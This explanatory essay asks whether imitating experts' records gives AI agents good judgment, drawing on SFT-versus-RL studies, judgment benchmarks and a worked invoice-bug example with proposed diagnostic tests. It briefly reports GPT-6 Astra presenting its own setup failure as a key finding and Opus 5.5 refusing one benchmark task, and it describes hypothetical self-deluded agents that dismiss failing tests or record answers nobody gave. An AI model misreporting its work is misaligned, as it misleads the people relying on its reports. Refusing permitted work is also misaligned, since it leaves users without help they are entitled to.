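*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another. In one task, the card game GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four cards to reach a target number. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Another task is to find a route through city streets. Models trained by reinforcement learning performed better with the new rules and with unfamiliar images, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tended to keep applying the old rules.

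If a jack is always worth ten in the training data, a model can fit every example either by memorizing that value or by reading it from the current rules. The invoice data had the same problem when the sender's name and the list of callers predicted the fix equally well. Rewarding correct answers doesn't favor checking the rules either, because both approaches earn the reward during training. The advantage of reinforcement learning must therefore come from something else.

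One possible reason that reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the choice of training examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, which studies models that handle both images and text, narrows the gap by filtering the SFT data. RL with GRPO does some filtering automatically, because it learns nothing from problems that the model always or never solves. If filtering explains most of the gap, some of the weakness attributed to imitation is due to badly chosen examples.

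Imitation also contributed to the reinforcement learning results. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* found that models needed SFT first to make their output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

### Learning to experiment by watching

An expert who doesn't yet know the answer is much better to imitate. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) tested whether a learner can acquire a strategy for experimenting from recordings of an expert's experiments. The expert changes one thing at a time to find out what causes what, then uses the result to reach a goal. Agents that had only imitated these recordings could apply the strategy to causal links that never appeared in their training data.

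The averaging formula shows why imitation works here but fails in the tiger puzzle. The expert's choices depend only on the results so far, which the recording contains. If *h* is the visible history, her policy is π_E(*a* | *h*), with no hidden context *c*, so averaging over *c* loses nothing. Self-delusion doesn't arise either, because her actions reveal nothing that isn't already in the history.

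Explanations helped the agents learn and could also help with the invoice bug. If the developer writes "I'm looking up the callers because this will change their totals", she states the cause of her decision, which can't be identified from the sender's name.

The researchers acknowledge that their environments were simplified and that learning by acting can still be much more effective than learning by watching. They expect models fine-tuned in an active setting to develop more robust strategies in general. Still, their result is another reason to record the newcomer's work.

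### Can imitation teach a model to keep learning?

An expert also improves over the years. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most current AI systems lack this ability, and a language model typically retains nothing from one conversation to the next.

Some alignment researchers argue that imitation can't teach a model to keep learning as an expert does, however complete the records are. Suppose a program learns a video game by trial and error, and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trains on recordings of its whole progress, from random button-pressing to mastery. The transformer may learn to imitate both the beginner and the master. But the program improved by repeatedly changing its own parameters, while the transformer's parameters are fixed once training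 ends.

To keep improving beyond the recordings, the transformer would have to reproduce, in its temporary activations, what another learning algorithm does over millions of parameter updates. An ideal learner that could consider every possible program would find that algorithm, but a transformer can learn only what its own network can compute. By the same reasoning, a model could imitate a student before and after a month of studying advanced mathematics, but it couldn't imitate the learning that took place during that month.

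One reply is that a model can write notes. After fixing a bug, an agent can record where the fault was and read the note next time. Writing also lets the model do more computation in sequence. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, but the model can continue from what it has written, so it can take as many steps in a row as it needs.

Skeptics answer that the model still has to understand its notes. A note about eigenvectors is useless to a reader who has never learned what a matrix is. The model reads every note with the same fixed parameters, whereas a person who studies a textbook for months becomes better at reading it. Defenders respond that training could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and that its stored activations for earlier text can serve much the same purpose as changed parameters.

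To help settle this, researchers could cut off the recordings while the game-playing program is still improving and check whether the imitator gets better than anything it saw. Reaching the program's level faster than the program did wouldn't be enough, because the imitator might simply have learned the game from the recordings.

The skeptics' argument is too strong for very simple learning algorithms, since Schmied and colleagues' small model learned to imitate the bandit algorithm UCB. But everything UCB learns fits into a count and an average reward for each arm. The argument is more convincing when it comes to learning new concepts that build on one another.

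A one-sentence note would be enough to record what the developer learned about the payments team. But she kept it in her head, so her records contain no note for an agent to imitate.

### How current agents perform on judgment

The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

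Epoch's choice of tasks may have contributed to the clean sweep. In an earlier round, the group removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

GPT-6 Astra also showed poor judgment in the earlier round. It ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a chart crammed with information, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. Fable had seen many examples of Epoch's charts, but finished charts don't show what the designer decided to leave out.

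Two other benchmarks compare models' preferences and ideas with those of researchers. Anthropic's TASTE (August 2026) has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. It estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is close to what guessing could produce with so few pairs. For *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both benchmarks reward resemblance to human researchers, so a model with better judgment would lose points where it disagreed with them.

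*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured results instead. It has eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The tested model designs the experiments and interprets the outcomes, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, carries them out. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end processor. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, at least two per task, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

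If the best expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and a model needs 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. It refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result.

The transcripts show that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a weakness the multiplier doesn't reflect. In the strongest human attempts, researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Measuring the variation doesn't directly improve the score, but it helps a researcher decide which later improvements to believe.

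Jaffe and Sherburn also found no invented methods among 540 submissions by models, though none of the human submissions contained one either.

The tasks may explain much of the difference between Epoch's results and TasteVal's. TasteVal gives quick, reliable scores, whereas Epoch's models often had to figure out for themselves what would make their work good. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. But with so few tasks, the drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts still had the scoring function. TasteVal also gives models the problem to solve, so it doesn't test whether they can choose a good problem.

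We can't tell from either study what imitation taught these models, because AI companies also train them by reinforcement learning. In its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Opus 5.5 may have learned to choose experiments from papers, from trial and error, or from both. GPT-6 Astra may have presented its setup error as a finding because published papers rarely describe failed pilots, or because some grader rewarded interesting findings.

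To isolate the effect of imitation, researchers would have to train several copies of one base model differently. One could learn from finished work, another from recordings of the process and a third by reinforcement learning. The researchers would then need tests that can distinguish good judgment from work that resembles the expert's.

### Why the finished patch isn't enough

Take the 70/30 version of the invoice bug again, with a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary local fix and 20 for a wrong change to the library. A company could grade agents by how often they choose the same fix as the developer:

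| What the agent does | Same fix as the developer | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Always changes the library | 70% | 6.00 |
| Changes the library 70% of the time at random | 58% | 4.41 |
| Always makes the local fix | 30% | 0.70 |
| Asks first, then chooses | 100% | The cost of asking |

Among the agents that don't ask, those that look more like the developer do more harm. The invoice program's own tests would be a worse measure than comparing patches. Both fixes correct the invoice total, so all four agents would score 100% unless somebody also ran the payments team's tests.

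The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5's work was at least as good on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark first came out. A client deciding whether to hire an agent needs a figure like this, but it doesn't show whether the agent found out what the client needed or guessed correctly. An agent that guessed could fail when the next client needs something else.

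### Four tests

A test of judgment has to examine decisions as well as products. *DesignTaste* (2026) describes one such test, the Tasteful Agent benchmark by Pan and colleagues. A model must choose a course of action at decision points taken from engineering and research tasks, without knowing the outcomes.

For the invoice bug, a company could build a practice environment that contains the invoice program, the shared library and a simulated colleague who answers messages. The payments team's code would be out of reach, as it was in the original records. Four changes to this environment would help to identify what an agent had learned. The table gives the result to expect if an agent had only one of the problems:

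| Problem | Two look-alike jobs | Sender's name swapped | Unchecked claim in the history | Only the colleague knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden context | Same odds for both, until someone attaches the list of callers | No change | Little effect | Guesses, usually the library |
| Causal confusion | Same fix for both, even with the list attached | The fix changes | The fix still follows the sender | Ignores the answer and follows the sender |
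| Self-delusion | Invents a reason for whichever fix it started | No change | Keeps the library edit and dismisses a failed test | Writes down an answer nobody gave |
| Missing actions | Right in both, if someone attaches the list | No change | Doesn't ask about the failure | Never asks, but uses an answer that someone supplies |
| None (good judgment) | Right in both | No change | Checks the claim | Asks, then acts on the answer |

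Real agents will probably have several of these problems at once, so the company would need many versions of each test.

Two look-alike jobs have the same bug report, sender and visible code, but the payments team relies on the old rounding in only one of them. An agent passes the pair only if it gets both jobs right. An agent that always changes the library gets half of the jobs right but passes no pairs. One that changes it at random 70% of the time passes 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of pairs.

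The company should then repeat the test with an attached list of what each calling program expects. If the agent gets both jobs right, it was missing information. If it still makes the same fix in both, it is relying on something else in the report, or it never learned to use such a list.

If the agent seems to rely on the sender, the company can test this by replacing the billing team's name with the sales team's and changing nothing else. Swapping the name is better than deleting it because a report with no sender would itself be unusual. The company should also rewrite some reports from scratch to remove the billing team's writing style.

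It also helps to test how well an agent can score using the cue alone. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, did this with a pilot benchmark of 250 pairs of designs. Always choosing the first design in a pair matched the human experts' choices 95.6% of the time, and following a clue in the filenames matched them 91.2% of the time. A model could therefore have scored above 90% without looking at the designs. Removing a cue makes a test fairer, though the test may still not measure judgment. Randomizing the order removed the first shortcut, but all five models tested then got perfect scores in the craft categories because those pairs were too easy.

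Here the agent takes over a job with a flawed starting point. The library edit is already in place, and the history includes the sentence "No other team relies on the old rounding", although the log shows that nobody asked. Then a test in the payments code fails.

Suppose this test fails 90% of the time when the payments team relies on the old rounding, and 5% of the time for unrelated reasons when it doesn't. The chance that the library edit is safe should then fall from 70% to

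$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.9} \approx 11\%$$

A self-deluded agent also treats the sentence as evidence. If the developer always wrote it when the edit was safe, and only 1% of the time when it wasn't, the agent's estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.01 \times 0.9} \approx 93\%$$

The first agent would stop and investigate, and the second would blame the test. Running the same job without the sentence shows how much difference the sentence makes. It should make no difference, because nobody checked the claim.

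An agent may also fail here because of covariate shift, since its training data may contain no half-finished mistakes. An agent failing for this reason is more likely to reread the same files or make unrelated edits, with or without the sentence, whereas a self-deluded agent confidently continues with the library fix.

**A job where the agent should ask.** In the last test, the colleague knows the deciding fact, but it isn't in anything the agent can open. Asking is worthwhile whenever the penalty for interrupting the colleague is less than 0.7, the average penalty for always making the local fix. The company has to decide how much its colleagues' time is worth before it can count not asking as a mistake.

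The test also needs jobs where asking is pointless, such as correcting a misspelled variable name, so that an agent that asks about everything doesn't get full marks. If an agent never asks, the company can add a line to its instructions saying that colleagues answer messages. If the agent then asks at the right times, it already knew how to use a colleague's help, but imitating the developer's records had not led it to do so.

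The colleague's answer should vary between otherwise identical runs. An agent that has learned only to send a message before a patch will change the library even when the colleague replies that the payments team relies on the old rounding.
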